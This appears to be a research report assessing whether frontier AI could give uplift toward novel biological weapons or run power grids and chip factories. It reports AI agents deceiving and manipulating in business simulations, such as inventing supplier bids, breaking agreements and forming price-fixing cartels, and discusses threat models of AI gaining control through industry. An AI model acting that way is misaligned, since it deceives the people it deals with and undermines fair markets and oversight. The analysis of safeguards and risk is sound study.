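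Righetti does the calculation separately for laboratory biologists with doctorates, science and engineering graduates, and 200 million other people, then adds up the results. He assumes that the biologists are about ten times as likely to try as the graduates. But a good coach only doubles the share of biologists who could do the work, from 20% to 40%, while it raises the share of graduates from 1% to 11%. He values the 12,000 extra deaths in his main scenario at about $100 billion a year, which he says would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

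The least certain estimate is the chance that someone tries, because hardly anyone ever has and there is almost no data to base it on. If the true figure were one in a million, every death toll in the table would be ten times as large, but the ratio between the columns would stay the same. The method is therefore more reliable for estimating how much AI multiplies the risk than for estimating how large the risk is.

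Righetti assumed that coaching would add 10 percentage points to the share of graduates who could do the work. The trial by Hong and colleagues, of which he was a senior author, partly tests this. The share of participants who finished was 1.4 points lower in the AI group than in the internet group. A rough calculation from the numbers who finished puts the true difference between 10 points in the internet group's favour and 7 points in the AI group's. The trial therefore couldn't rule out that AI doubled the completion rate, but it probably does rule out a 10-point gain from mid-2025 models, at least for mostly undergraduate novices with eight weeks to learn.

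### The cost of blocking biology questions

A company that acts on the threshold has to block dangerous questions without blocking too many harmless ones, which is hard when attackers are so rare. Suppose one biology question in a million comes from someone planning an attack, and a filter catches 99% of these but also blocks 1% of the rest. It would block about 10,000 questions from innocent users for every one it blocks from an attacker.

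Many legitimate questions look like dangerous ones. Developing a live vaccine, for example, means growing the pathogen it protects against. Constantin notes that, according to Anthropic, attackers exploit this by presenting dangerous requests as ordinary research.

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a filter sent almost all biology questions to Claude Opus 5, an older and less capable model. Users complained that the filter caught harmless requests and that some sessions stopped in the middle of a task. Earlier, looser safeguards had blocked too little. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, which used models from 2025, 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past them.

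On August 6, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had rewritten its filter's rules and that biology questions now went to the older model about 85% less often. People can again ask about symptoms, laboratory results and basic biology, while the filter still covers areas such as virology and toxicology. The 85% figure shows how much the change helped users, but to judge how it affected safety, outsiders would also need to know how many dangerous questions the old filter caught that the new one misses.

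## Can AI design and build new organisms, or replace the rare experts who can?

A person can copy a known organism by following steps that others have already worked out, but people making a new one have to find out what works, usually through many rounds of trial and error.

Biological engineers organise this work as a cycle. A company that wants yeast to produce a medicine designs a change to the yeast's DNA, builds the altered yeast, tests how much medicine it makes, and uses the result to design the next version. Once a version is good enough, the company scales up from flasks to large tanks, where yeast often behaves differently because heat and oxygen don't spread evenly. AI helps much more with some of these stages than with others.

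| Stage | What AI systems do now | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Generate proteins and the genomes of very small viruses; choose and run design software | Set the goal, usually pick a starting point, and decide which designs are worth making |
| Build | Write instructions for robots that assemble DNA | Supply the materials and keep the machines running |
| Test | Choose experiments, analyse results and propose the next round | Set up the measurements and do most of the work with living material |
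| Scale up | Help with calculations and troubleshooting, with little published evidence of more | Nearly everything |

AI has advanced furthest in design because software can generate and compare millions of candidates before anyone makes one, while building and testing take equipment, materials and time for cells to grow.

### Design tools and the agents that run them

A biological design tool is a model trained on biological data that predicts or generates proteins, genes or genomes. It learns patterns from biological sequences roughly as a language model learns them from text. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews what these tools have achieved. ProGen generated enzymes that worked about as well as natural ones, although some shared as little as 31% of their sequence with natural proteins. Evo 2, which generates DNA, was trained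 on about nine trillion letters of it.

Using biological design tools takes training. The tools can't interpret a request in plain English or work out why a run failed, and users have to choose the right tool, prepare the input and recognise a bad result. A general model such as Claude can do much of that work, because it can read papers, write code and plan a project. People therefore need much less training to use an agent that combines a general model with design tools.

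Anthropic gave Mythos 5 design tools and no human help. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*, the model chose where on each target a new protein should attach, ran the software and fixed its own errors. Anthropic says the model produced strong drug candidates for 9 of 14 targets and matched or beat experienced human operators.

Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes another campaign, in which people provided little beyond the opening prompt. Two slightly older models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, designed proteins for 15 targets, and more than 20% of the designs attached to their target as intended.

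The success rate determines how much laboratory work a project needs. If each design works with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* designs works is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If 5% of designs succeed, a laboratory has to test 59 to have a 95% chance of at least one success, compared with only 14 if 20% succeed. In Anthropic's campaign, success rates ranged from 0% to 90% depending on the target. Where the true rate is close to zero, testing a few dozen more designs hardly helps.

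Success with proteins is also only weak evidence that AI can design or build organisms. Chan and colleagues point out that predicting a structure, improving an existing protein, designing a new one and constructing a working organism are separate achievements. BusinessToday's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5.2 accurately predicted the structures of 28 of 34 virus protein shells. That result is impressive, but designing a virus would require far more.

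### Viruses that a genome model designed

The clearest case of AI designing something that reproduces is the bacteriophage experiment, first made public in 2025. Evo 2 and its predecessor, Evo, generated the designs. Of those that researchers made and tested, 16, or about 5%, produced working viruses. People chose the natural virus to start from, trained the models further on its relatives, decided which designs to make, and did the laboratory work.

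The natural virus, ΦX174, has a genome of about 5,400 letters, while *E. coli*, the bacterium it infects, has about 4.6 million. Many biologists don't count viruses as organisms, since they can't reproduce without a host cell. Evo 2 does worse on longer stretches of DNA. Chan and colleagues cite findings that its sequences often lack the large-scale organisation of real genomes.

Researchers disagree about how new the 16 viruses are. Their designers reported substantial novelty, but Black and colleagues found that Evo 2's working phage genomes stay evolutionarily close to known ones. Both could be right, because a genome can differ from every known virus at many positions and still have the same overall plan as its relatives. This suggests that the model produces variants of existing viruses rather than new kinds. That limit is less reassuring when the existing viruses are already dangerous.

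According to Chan and colleagues, no published study has shown AI designing a new human pathogen that then worked in experiments.

Most laboratories turn a design into a physical molecule by ordering DNA from companies, many of which check orders for hazardous sequences. In 2025, researchers led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that the screening software missed many hazardous proteins that AI tools had redesigned. They worked with the software's makers on an update, which caught about 97% of the redesigned proteins most likely to still work.

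### Laboratories that AI directs

Robots already do routine work in many laboratories, but somebody has to program them. Chan and colleagues report that every AI agent tested on ABC-Bench did better than the median human expert at tasks that included automating laboratory work. In three follow-up experiments, a robot followed instructions written by OpenAI's o4-mini-high and assembled DNA with the expected sequences. BioMARS, a system that combines AI agents with a two-armed robot, writes its own procedures, detects errors and grows cells about as well as people do by hand.

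OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks have tried this on a much larger scale. In February 2026 they reported that GPT-5 had directed an automated laboratory through six rounds of experiments, planning each round from the results of the last. The laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures for producing proteins without living cells, and the cost of making one particular protein fell by 40%. People still prepared materials and looked after the equipment.

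This task suited AI well because it had a clear score to improve, which was cost. Success is harder to measure with one number for an organism that has to survive, reproduce and do something useful, and a project to build one may get no useful result until several parts work together.

General-purpose robots could eventually do the laboratory work that specialised machines can't. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.2 can control robots in tasks it was never trained to do, such as unscrewing a bottle cap. On a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, it outperformed most AI systems built specifically to control robots. Laboratory work needs more reliability than a demonstration does, because a robot that gets each step right 98% of the time would complete 50 steps without a mistake only about 36% of the time.

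Even when an experiment works, people may disagree about how much the AI contributed. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. According to The New York Times, a group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, the group may already have done the hardest part. Claude could still have added something valuable, but the discovery would be poor evidence that a model can replace such a group. To judge Claude's contribution, outsiders would need to know what the scientists told it and what it worked out from there.

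### How Anthropic tests for CB-2

Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, CB-2, concerns whether a model can stand in for a leading specialist on a well-funded team. As with known weapons, Anthropic has to rely on indirect tests, which its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 describes.

Some of the tests are automated. In one, the model has to learn how RNA sequences affect a measured result and then design better sequences. Anthropic compares the model's work with that of 57 people from the leading edge of machine learning for biology. The model gets two hours and a million tokens, which cost about $50. A well-funded team would spend far more, so the score may be lower than such a team could achieve. In another test, the model has to predict which variants of a virus shell used in gene therapy will work.

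Anthropic also asks specialists to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model, generally using a version without its usual safety training. They rate its uplift on a scale from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search, to 4, for crucial insights that few experts in the world could provide. The biologists gave Mythos 5.1 a median of 2, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time. Two of the chemists compared it with a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it a 0. No expert has given any model a 4. Because there are so few raters and they disagree so widely, their ratings can't reliably show a small improvement from one model to the next.

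The most direct test of whether AI can replace specialists compares them with other biologists. Anthropic and an outside firm, Frontier Design Group, formed five teams, each with a PhD biologist and an expert in using language models. Two of the biologists specialized in plant diseases, and three were general microbiologists. The teams had 16 hours to write a plan for protecting a crop from an imaginary engineered disease.

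If the model supplies specialist knowledge, the general microbiologists should do about as well as the specialists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic agrees with Frontier Design Group that the generalists largely overcame the gap in expertise.

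Five teams are too few to show much, although this result sounds close to what the threshold describes. Even if the two specialist teams had taken the top two places, that would happen by chance one time in ten, because there are ten ways to pick two teams from five. The teams only had to write a plan, and the specialists also had the model, so the exercise didn't compare the generalists with a world-leading specialist working without it.

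The specialists did catch one problem the model hadn't flagged. Several resistance genes acted on connected pathways, which created a tradeoff between them. A team without a specialist might discover such a problem only after months of failed experiments.

### Fifteen days of work in 16 hours

Anthropic ran a larger exercise for Mythos 5.2, and Mowshowitz quotes the results. Sixteen participants worked on a bacteriophage scenario and another sixteen on one about rare-earth elements, metals used in products such as magnets. They again had 16 hours. Thirteen of the bacteriophage participants and 14 of the rare-earth participants said they could not have finished in that time without the model.

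Graders estimated that the reports produced with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 days for those produced with Opus 5.5. If a working day is eight hours, the teams finished in two days, which implies that Mythos 5.2 made them about 7.5 times as fast and Opus 5.5 about 4.2 times. Graders' estimates are much weaker evidence than a timed comparison, but the increase is large.

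However, no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the report with the best overall score came from a team of phage experts. The model helped teams write plans much faster, but the graders didn't think the plans were likely to work. Saving two weeks of planning would be of little use to a weapons project that then failed in the laboratory.

A score of 3 is also hard to interpret without knowing what a world-leading specialist would score in the same 16 hours. If a specialist would score 8, Mythos 5.2 is far from replacing one, but if a specialist would also score 3, the low scores reflect the short deadline or strict graders rather than a weakness of the model.

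Anthropic based its judgement partly on the mistakes Mythos 5.2 made. It found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing papers that were only loosely relevant and treating minor variations on existing work as important novelties. In September it had found similar faults in Mythos 5.1, which gave overly optimistic plans, presented guesses as figures and sometimes got quantities wrong by about a factor of ten. Users who knew how to challenge these errors usually caught them, while others carried them forward.

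This is a good argument that the threshold has not been reached, because the model has not replaced leading specialists if a team still needs one to find its mistakes. But laboratory results can also reveal mistakes, though more slowly, and a well-funded team might be able to afford several failed attempts. Some of the teams' difficulties also came from the software around the model, which a developer could fix without improving the model.

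Anthropic's accounts of its models' creativity also seem to conflict. In June it presented Mythos 5 as the first model to consistently produce novel and convincing scientific hypotheses, The Decoder reports. In blind comparisons, its scientists preferred Mythos 5's hypotheses to those of weaker Claude models about 80% of the time. Three months later, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 rarely generated novel ideas and kept returning to the same design. These accounts may both be true, because a model can produce better ideas than its predecessors and still fall well short of a leading scientist. But a company has reason to emphasise a model's originality when selling it and to play it down when assessing its danger, so outsiders should want both claims to be based on the same test.

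### No score named in advance

Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 did not reach CB-2, but he objects that Anthropic never said what score would have led it to conclude otherwise. Each model does a little better than the last, and each time Anthropic decides afterwards whether the improvement was enough. He doubts this method would give advance warning of the model that overcomes the remaining weaknesses.

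The objection matters more as the judgement becomes harder to make. In June, Anthropic called its decision that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Without a number, outsiders can't tell how much closer Mythos 5.2 is to CB-2.

Anthropic does name scores in advance for its automated tests on known weapons. For example, it considers a score above 0.80 notable on two long virology tasks, and Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87. From these and other results, Anthropic concluded only that the model may have reached the lower threshold, CB-1. A score named in advance therefore doesn't have to determine automatically whether a model has reached a threshold, but outsiders can use it to see when a result is important enough to need an explanation.

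A fixed score would work less well for the 16-hour exercise, because a 5 for feasibility could mean different things in different scenarios or from different graders. Anthropic could use a comparison instead, for instance by promising to treat CB-2 as reached if generalist teams with the model do as well as world-leading specialists without it, over at least 20 teams and several scenarios. The same graders would score both groups, so their strictness would matter less. The main difficulty is recruiting the specialists, since Anthropic itself says there are very few.

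Deciding whether a model has reached CB-2 currently makes less practical difference than it might seem. Anthropic judged that neither Mythos 5 nor Mythos 5.1 had reached it, but still restricted their use for biology research that could serve both peaceful and harmful ends. The restrictions were sensible because the judgement was so uncertain. With them already in place, a formal declaration would mostly inform governments and the public, who can't see the evidence themselves.

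### Ranking biological AI by capability, access and consequence

CB-2 covers only Anthropic's models, while many biological design tools come from universities and small companies that have no such policy. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 AI tools for biology across 76 countries. Developers released almost as many in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. The survey examined 57 leading tools closely and rated some of them potentially dangerous. Of those, 61.5% were fully open-source. The survey found no correlation between a tool's usefulness for misuse and how easy it was to obtain, so developers were apparently not restricting the more dangerous ones.

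One proposal is to rank biological AI by what it can do, who can use it and how much harm could result, with stricter rules for higher ranks. Chan and colleagues want responsibilities to be proportional to capability, with most attention on abilities that could contribute to large-scale harm. A tool that improves industrial enzymes would then face few restrictions, even if it generated very unusual sequences.

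They also want evaluators to report uplift separately for different kinds of user. A state gains less than a lone attacker relative to what it already has, but even a small gain could matter more because the state has the specialists and equipment to use it. An insider at a research institute could get past controls that would stop an outsider. CB-2 covers only one kind of user, a well-funded team that lacks a particular expert.

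Combining the three factors into one score would hide important differences. Suppose a regulator scores each factor from 1 to 3 and multiplies the scores. A modest tool that anyone can download, in an area where misuse could be catastrophic, gets 1 × 3 × 3 = 9. A much more capable agent in the same area, open only to vetted scientists, gets 3 × 1 × 3 = 9. The regulator could make the agent safer by tightening the vetting, but it can't recall a tool that thousands of people have already downloaded. The regulator would do better to publish the three scores separately.

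AI companies already give some users more access to biology capabilities than others. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model with different safeguards. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research tasks, but organisations can apply to use Mythos for them. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than its predecessor, and Anthropic says its safeguards are just as robust. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a biology model the company offers only to trusted organisations with qualified scientists.

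Fable and Mythos would get the same result in a CB-2 test, because the threshold concerns what the underlying model can do. A ranking that also accounted for access would put Fable lower. It would better reflect the present risk to the public, but it would be wrong as soon as someone stole the model or found a way around its filters.

An open model's capability score also has to account for abilities that users can add. Evo 2's developers left viruses known to infect humans out of its training data, but other researchers later trained the model further and gave it a modest version of one of the missing abilities. Chan and colleagues therefore conclude that leaving out data is not enough by itself.

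Tools can also be more dangerous in combination. A design tool that only specialists can operate might deserve a low rank until a general agent can operate it for anyone. Regulators would then have to assess combinations, and ten agents with 1,107 tools make more than 11,000 pairs. They could test only a small share, probably starting with the most capable agents and the tools that the survey rated potentially dangerous.

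## Could an AI system run a power grid, a chip factory or another very large project?

Unlike an engineered organism, which can grow by itself, a power grid or a chip factory needs a large organisation to build and run it. An AI system able to run very large projects could do that organisation's work by planning, financing, building and operating physical works that many countries depend on. People or robots would do the manual labour on its instructions.

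Breaking into infrastructure is a cyber capability, separate from the ability to run it. An attacker may need only one weakness to black out a city, but keeping its power on takes many correct decisions every day for decades. A blackout would also be of limited use to an AI system that ran on the same electricity and couldn't restore it.

Control over energy, chips and factories is dangerous because whoever has it needs other people less. Even a dictator depends on the people who run the power stations and make the weapons, and they can strike, leave or refuse. If an AI system did their work, the system, or the few people directing it, could do without everyone else's cooperation. Narayanan and Kapoor find it reassuring that intelligence alone doesn't give an AI system money, equipment or legal authority, but a system that ran a country's industry would have much of that. Forethought recommends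 spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, which would make it harder for any one group to control them all.

The work divides into five functions.

| Function | For a power grid | For a chip factory |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering design | Deciding where lines and power stations go | Laying out clean rooms, machines, power and water |
| Money and contracts | Borrowing billions, buying land and fuel | Ordering machines years ahead, signing up customers |
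| Directing people and other agents | Scheduling construction and repair crews | Coordinating contractors, then shifts of technicians |
| Physical labour | Putting up pylons, replacing transformers | Pouring concrete, installing and mending machines |
| Operating control systems | Matching supply to demand from second to second | Keeping hundreds of production steps within tolerance |

### Engineering design

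Engineers can simulate much of a chip or a grid before building it, so an AI agent can try thousands of designs and keep the ones that score best. Agents already do this kind of work well. For example, Claude Mythos Preview made training code 52 times as fast. Agents can also work this way on a large scale. In July 2026, they took 11 days to port Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, which means they rewrote it for a different language or system. The job came to 535,496 lines, or nearly 49,000 a day. It suited agents well because they could see from the old program what the new one had to do.

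A new factory often has no earlier version to check against, and a simulation covers only what its designers thought to include. Models' grasp of physical space has also improved unevenly. In *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by letting them run businesses, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 did worse than earlier models on Blueprint-Bench 2, a test of spatial reasoning.

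### Money and contracts

Most of the evidence on AI and money comes from tiny businesses. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test in which a model runs a vending machine for a year in simulation. The model orders stock, sets prices, negotiates with suppliers who may try to cheat it, and handles late deliveries and refund demands. Its score is the money it has at the end.

Andon Labs, which created the test, estimates that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports a record of $11,182 for Claude Opus 5, or about 18% of that. The comparison is rough because the human figure is an estimate. TechRepublic also describes the record run as a competition with other agents, which could have lowered profits.

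Opus 5 also made up bids from suppliers, broke agreements with rivals and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. Claude Fable 5 behaved similarly. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. In one game it planned to make a competitor depend on it for supplies so that it could dictate his prices. An AI system that controlled a country's energy or chips could use the same tactic on a much larger scale. A model told to make money in a game may behave differently with real customers, but anyone considering giving an AI system a real power grid and a profit target should want strong evidence of that.

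Real shops have been harder for AI systems to run than simulated ones. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes Claude running a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. At first the shop lost money, partly because employees talked Claude into selling things below cost. By December 2025, after Anthropic had brought in newer models and better tools, loss-making weeks had mostly stopped. One of the most useful changes was a rule requiring Claude to research prices and delivery times before quoting them.

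People still approved the purchases, stacked the shelves and stepped in to stop bad deals. The agent was ready to agree to a fixed price for onions to be bought in January, until an employee mentioned that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. A company that finances a power station signs far more complicated contracts, and it can't rely on an employee happening to know the relevant law.

Andon Labs went on to give agents whole businesses to run. It gave Luna, an agent built on Claude, $100,000 and a San Francisco shop with a three-year lease at $7,500 a month. Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles* reported an early loss of about $13,000. The founders told Observer, in *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), that they want to find out what agents can and can't handle. They are not trying to build a chain of shops.

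An AI agent called Mona has run a café in Stockholm since April 2026. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that Mona set up electricity and internet, advertised for staff, got a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. It was much worse at everyday ordering, and bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs as saying that Mona also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove.

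By May the café had taken in more than $5,700 and had less than $5,000 left of a budget of over $21,000, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *The barista is human* (2026). Much of the spending had gone on one-time setup costs. But the café was still losing money in November, according to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026). It made fewer than 10 sales on most days, and on many days running the model cost at least as much as the café took in.

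Mona's decision to stop ordering fresh food probably did a lot of the damage. According to Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026), it did so after noticing in the summer that some pastries went unsold. This ended the waste but also drove away people who wanted lunch. An AI system that made the same kind of mistake with a grid might close the spare power stations because they usually sit idle, even though the grid needs them on the coldest day of the year.

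These experiments are weak evidence about AI in general. No human manager ran a similar business on the same budget for comparison, and many new cafés fail. Luna's model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was also well short of the best available by the summer. But an advanced chip factory costs around $20 billion, nearly a million times Mona's budget, so even a healthy profit at the café would be very little evidence that an AI system could finance one.

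### Directing people and other agents

In August 2026 Luna, an AI store manager, recommended dismissing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but then lost track of it, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). It had given warnings and arranged extra training, but took no further action until Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules and reconsider. People at the company then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. One of the founders said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

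Forgetting is a serious weakness in the manager of a ten-year project. Andon Labs says it also caused some of Mona's odd orders, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once and loses track of older purchases. In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR lists learning on the job and flexible long-term memory among the abilities in which agents still lag behind people. Developers can give agents searchable records, but Luna didn't look for its policy even though it was on file.

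Agents also have trouble managing each other. In Project Vend, Anthropic added a second agent as chief executive to make the shopkeeper agent more disciplined. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and the chief executive approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Some nights the two agents talked for hours about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic thinks the chief executive had many of the shopkeeper's blind spots because both used the same underlying model. A third agent, which only designed merchandise, did better, probably because its job was clearly separate.

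People could also fool the agents about who was in charge. One employee persuaded the shopkeeper, without any evidence, that a whole department had voted on a name for the new chief executive. The shopkeeper eventually announced that a member of staff had been elected to the job. On a large construction project, thousands of contractors could try something similar, and some could profit from it.

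### Physical labour

In Butter-Bench, another Andon Labs test, a language model directs a robot through simple household tasks such as passing the butter. People completed the tasks 95% of the time and the best model did so 40% of the time, according to *Evaluating long horizon agent performance* (2026). Some models turned the robot in circles until they lost track of its position. The result predates Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic says can control robots in tasks it was never trained to do, so the best score today may be higher.

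Better models will help only if robots' bodies are good enough. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about robots and self-driving cars for years, disagree about whether they are. Cotra thinks the main problem is the robots' intelligence. Companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, and a much more capable AI system might find uses for them immediately. Lee thinks the bodies also fall far short. A human hand has a great many touch sensors and can pick up something fragile without crushing it. A human body can work for decades, while a robot that has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow wears out isn't worth buying.

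Lee's favourite example is Starship's delivery robot, a box on wheels that carries lunch at four miles an hour. Six years ago he thought such robots would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a lot, but the robots are still not everywhere, although he knows of no technical breakthrough they needed. He suspects that repairs, upkeep and thin profits held them back.

Lee expects companies to automate most factory work with cheap specialised machines that do 95% to 99% of a job, and to have people do the rest. If he is right, output could grow enormously while factories still needed people. The few remaining workers would also have a lot of power, since they could stop the factory by walking out.

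### Operating control systems for years

Conventional software already does much of the second-to-second control of power grids, following rules that engineers can inspect. In 2018, Google put AI in direct control of the cooling in some of its data centres. Every five minutes, the AI read thousands of sensors and chose settings to save energy. A separate control system checked its instructions against safety limits, and operators could take over at any time. This shows that AI can run part of an industrial plant when its job is narrow and both people and other software supervise it.

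Mistakes in running a whole grid can have much worse consequences. In August 2003 a software fault disabled the alarms in a control room in Ohio, so the operators didn't realise how serious their problems were. The blackout that followed affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada.

Failures like that are rare, which makes it hard to show that a new operator is safe. If a system runs for *T* years without a major failure, one can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*T* a year. To show that major failures happen less than once a decade, it would have to run for 30 years without one. Thirty similar grids could provide the same evidence in a year if they all used the same model throughout, but developers now release new models every few months.

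### How reliable each decision has to be

A large project can involve thousands of decisions that depend on each other. If each of *n* decisions is wrong with probability *e*, and someone catches and repairs a share *c* of the errors in time, then the chance that no error gets through is

(1 − *e*(1 − *c*))<sup>*n*</sup>

If a project requires 10,000 decisions and each is right 99.9% of the time, the chance that all are right is 0.0045%. If 99% of the errors are caught and repaired, the chance that none remain is about 90%.

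| Share of decisions right first time | No errors caught | 90% caught | 99% caught | 99.9% caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Practically zero | 0.0045% | 37% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 0.0045% | 37% | 90% | 99% |
| 99.99% | 37% | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |

In this formula, a tenfold cut in the share of errors that go uncaught has the same effect as a tenfold cut in the number of errors made. This helps AI systems, because checking work is often easier than getting it right the first time. Human organisations have always built large things with fallible people by having them check each other's work.

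The formula assumes that every kind of error is equally likely to be caught. Project Vend's chief executive suggests that this assumption can fail. A checker that is a copy of the model that made the mistake may find the same bad idea convincing, and adding more copies won't help much. A checker that looked only at food waste would have approved Mona's decision to stop buying pastries.

Many errors also don't matter. The café stayed in business despite the rubber gloves, and a builder can correct a wrong paint order. Other errors, such as pouring a foundation in the wrong place, are very hard to undo. An AI system that could identify which decisions needed a second opinion, and get one, could therefore succeed with a much lower average accuracy than the table suggests.

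### Robots that build robots

Suppose AI systems overcame these problems and did all the mental work of industry. In *The industrial explosion*, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought ask how fast the physical economy could then grow. They describe three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers and makes them far more productive, which they think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. In the second, robots replace the workers and build more robots and factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this stock of machines could double about once a year with current physical technology. In the third, extremely small machines build things atom by atom and could copy themselves within weeks or days.

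*When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Davidson and MacAskill, discusses the case for doubling times of a week. It also argues that a self-reinforcing loop is more likely in physical industry than in software. One good reason to think so is that a second factory can be a copy of the first, whereas researchers have to keep finding new ideas, and these get scarcer.

If the number of useful humanoid robots doubled every year, going from 10,000 to 100 million would still take a little over 13 years. Lee, who is much more sceptical, thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a good prototype to between 100 million and a billion robots. He therefore disagrees with the essay more about when growth will start than about its speed, since he thinks nobody is close to a good enough prototype.

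Growth also requires each robot to build more than one replacement before it wears out. To keep the numbers steady, a robot that lasts ten years has to build only one other, while one that lasts a week would have to build at a rate of 52 a year. Repairs can lengthen a robot's life, but they take up other robots' time. Lee's complaint about elbow motors is therefore a serious objection to the idea, at least until robots become more durable.

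Weekly doubling faces a more basic limit, because it would soon run into shortages of energy and materials. A machine that weighed one kilogram and doubled every week would weigh about 4.5 trillion tonnes after a year, several times the estimated weight of everything people have ever built. Such growth isn't physically absurd for a short time, though. A comment on the essay points out that fruit flies can double their biomass in one to three days. But flies do that by eating food that other organisms have grown, and nobody knows how to make flies, or anything like them, build a factory.

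Governments could slow this down by refusing permission to build mines and power stations, but some might decide not to. Davidson and MacAskill suggest that authoritarian states could have an advantage, so a country might fall behind in building the most capable AI and still lead in industry. If a country that produces 20% of the world's output doubled its economy every year while the rest of the world grew by 3% a year, it would produce more than everyone else combined in a little over two years. Once one country allows this kind of growth, others would have a strong reason to drop their own restrictions.

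### AI that could survive without people

Cotra proposes a "self-sufficient AI population" as a milestone that is easier to picture than "artificial general intelligence". This is a set of AI systems, with the chips, power stations, factories and robots they depend on, that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. To keep running, the AI systems would have to repair everything that wore out. To grow, they would eventually have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon, make chips and build more power stations, and later find substitutes for whatever ran out.

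The milestone matters to whether AI could cause human extinction, because AI systems that killed everyone before reaching it would also destroy themselves. Cotra doesn't think people are safe before then, because AI systems might take control of the world while still depending on people for physical work, or might trick or force people into building what they needed.

She thinks the milestone is possible within five years of January 2026 and more likely than not within ten. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he gives a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

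Tacit knowledge is one reason for the gap. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to get the factories working again, because thousands of specialists know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra replies that companies will train AI systems on this kind of work because chips are in such demand, and that a sufficiently intelligent system could do a new job badly at first and learn by trial and error. Her second reply is more convincing for jobs where mistakes do little damage than for a production line where each one ruins a batch of chips. But a worldwide industry with no people left in it could perhaps tolerate many ruined batches.

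They also disagree about whether society would let AI take over this work. Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay automation within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AI was capable of it. Her definition requires the automation to be in place, not merely possible, so keeping people in charge of power stations, as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, would delay the milestone.

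Full self-sufficiency would be a very late warning sign. Cotra suggests tracking how many people AI still needs, which she guesses is tens of millions today. This matters because an AI system, or a small group using one, could bribe or coerce a thousand people far more easily than ten million. Lee agrees that AI could run a society by directing people through cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them. But he thinks this would take tens of millions of people, because they would have to be on site everywhere from mines to telephone poles.

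Cotra has also described, in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, three levels of automation that apply to any industry:

- At *adequacy*, machines can just about keep producing something with no people at all. She doesn't think any major sector has reached this. Farms have plenty of machinery, but if nobody worked on them, they would produce nothing.
- At *parity*, losing the AI systems would slow the work more than losing all the people.
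- At *supremacy*, removing the people would speed the work up, as it already does in chess.

She expects AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity about two years after that, and supremacy within another year. She expects the production of chips, power and robots to follow, because the resulting AI systems could learn physical skills from far less data. This second prediction depends on the same disputed assumption as the view that automating AI research will also produce the other capabilities.

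### Why no developer tests for it

A developer can't run a realistic test of this capability in the weeks before it releases a model. A chip factory costs billions and takes years to build, and the model would be obsolete long before the factory opened. A smaller test, such as running a vending machine, leaves out most of what makes the real project hard. If an AI system ran the project with 5,000 engineers and the factory opened on time, it would also be difficult to tell how many of the system's mistakes the engineers had corrected.

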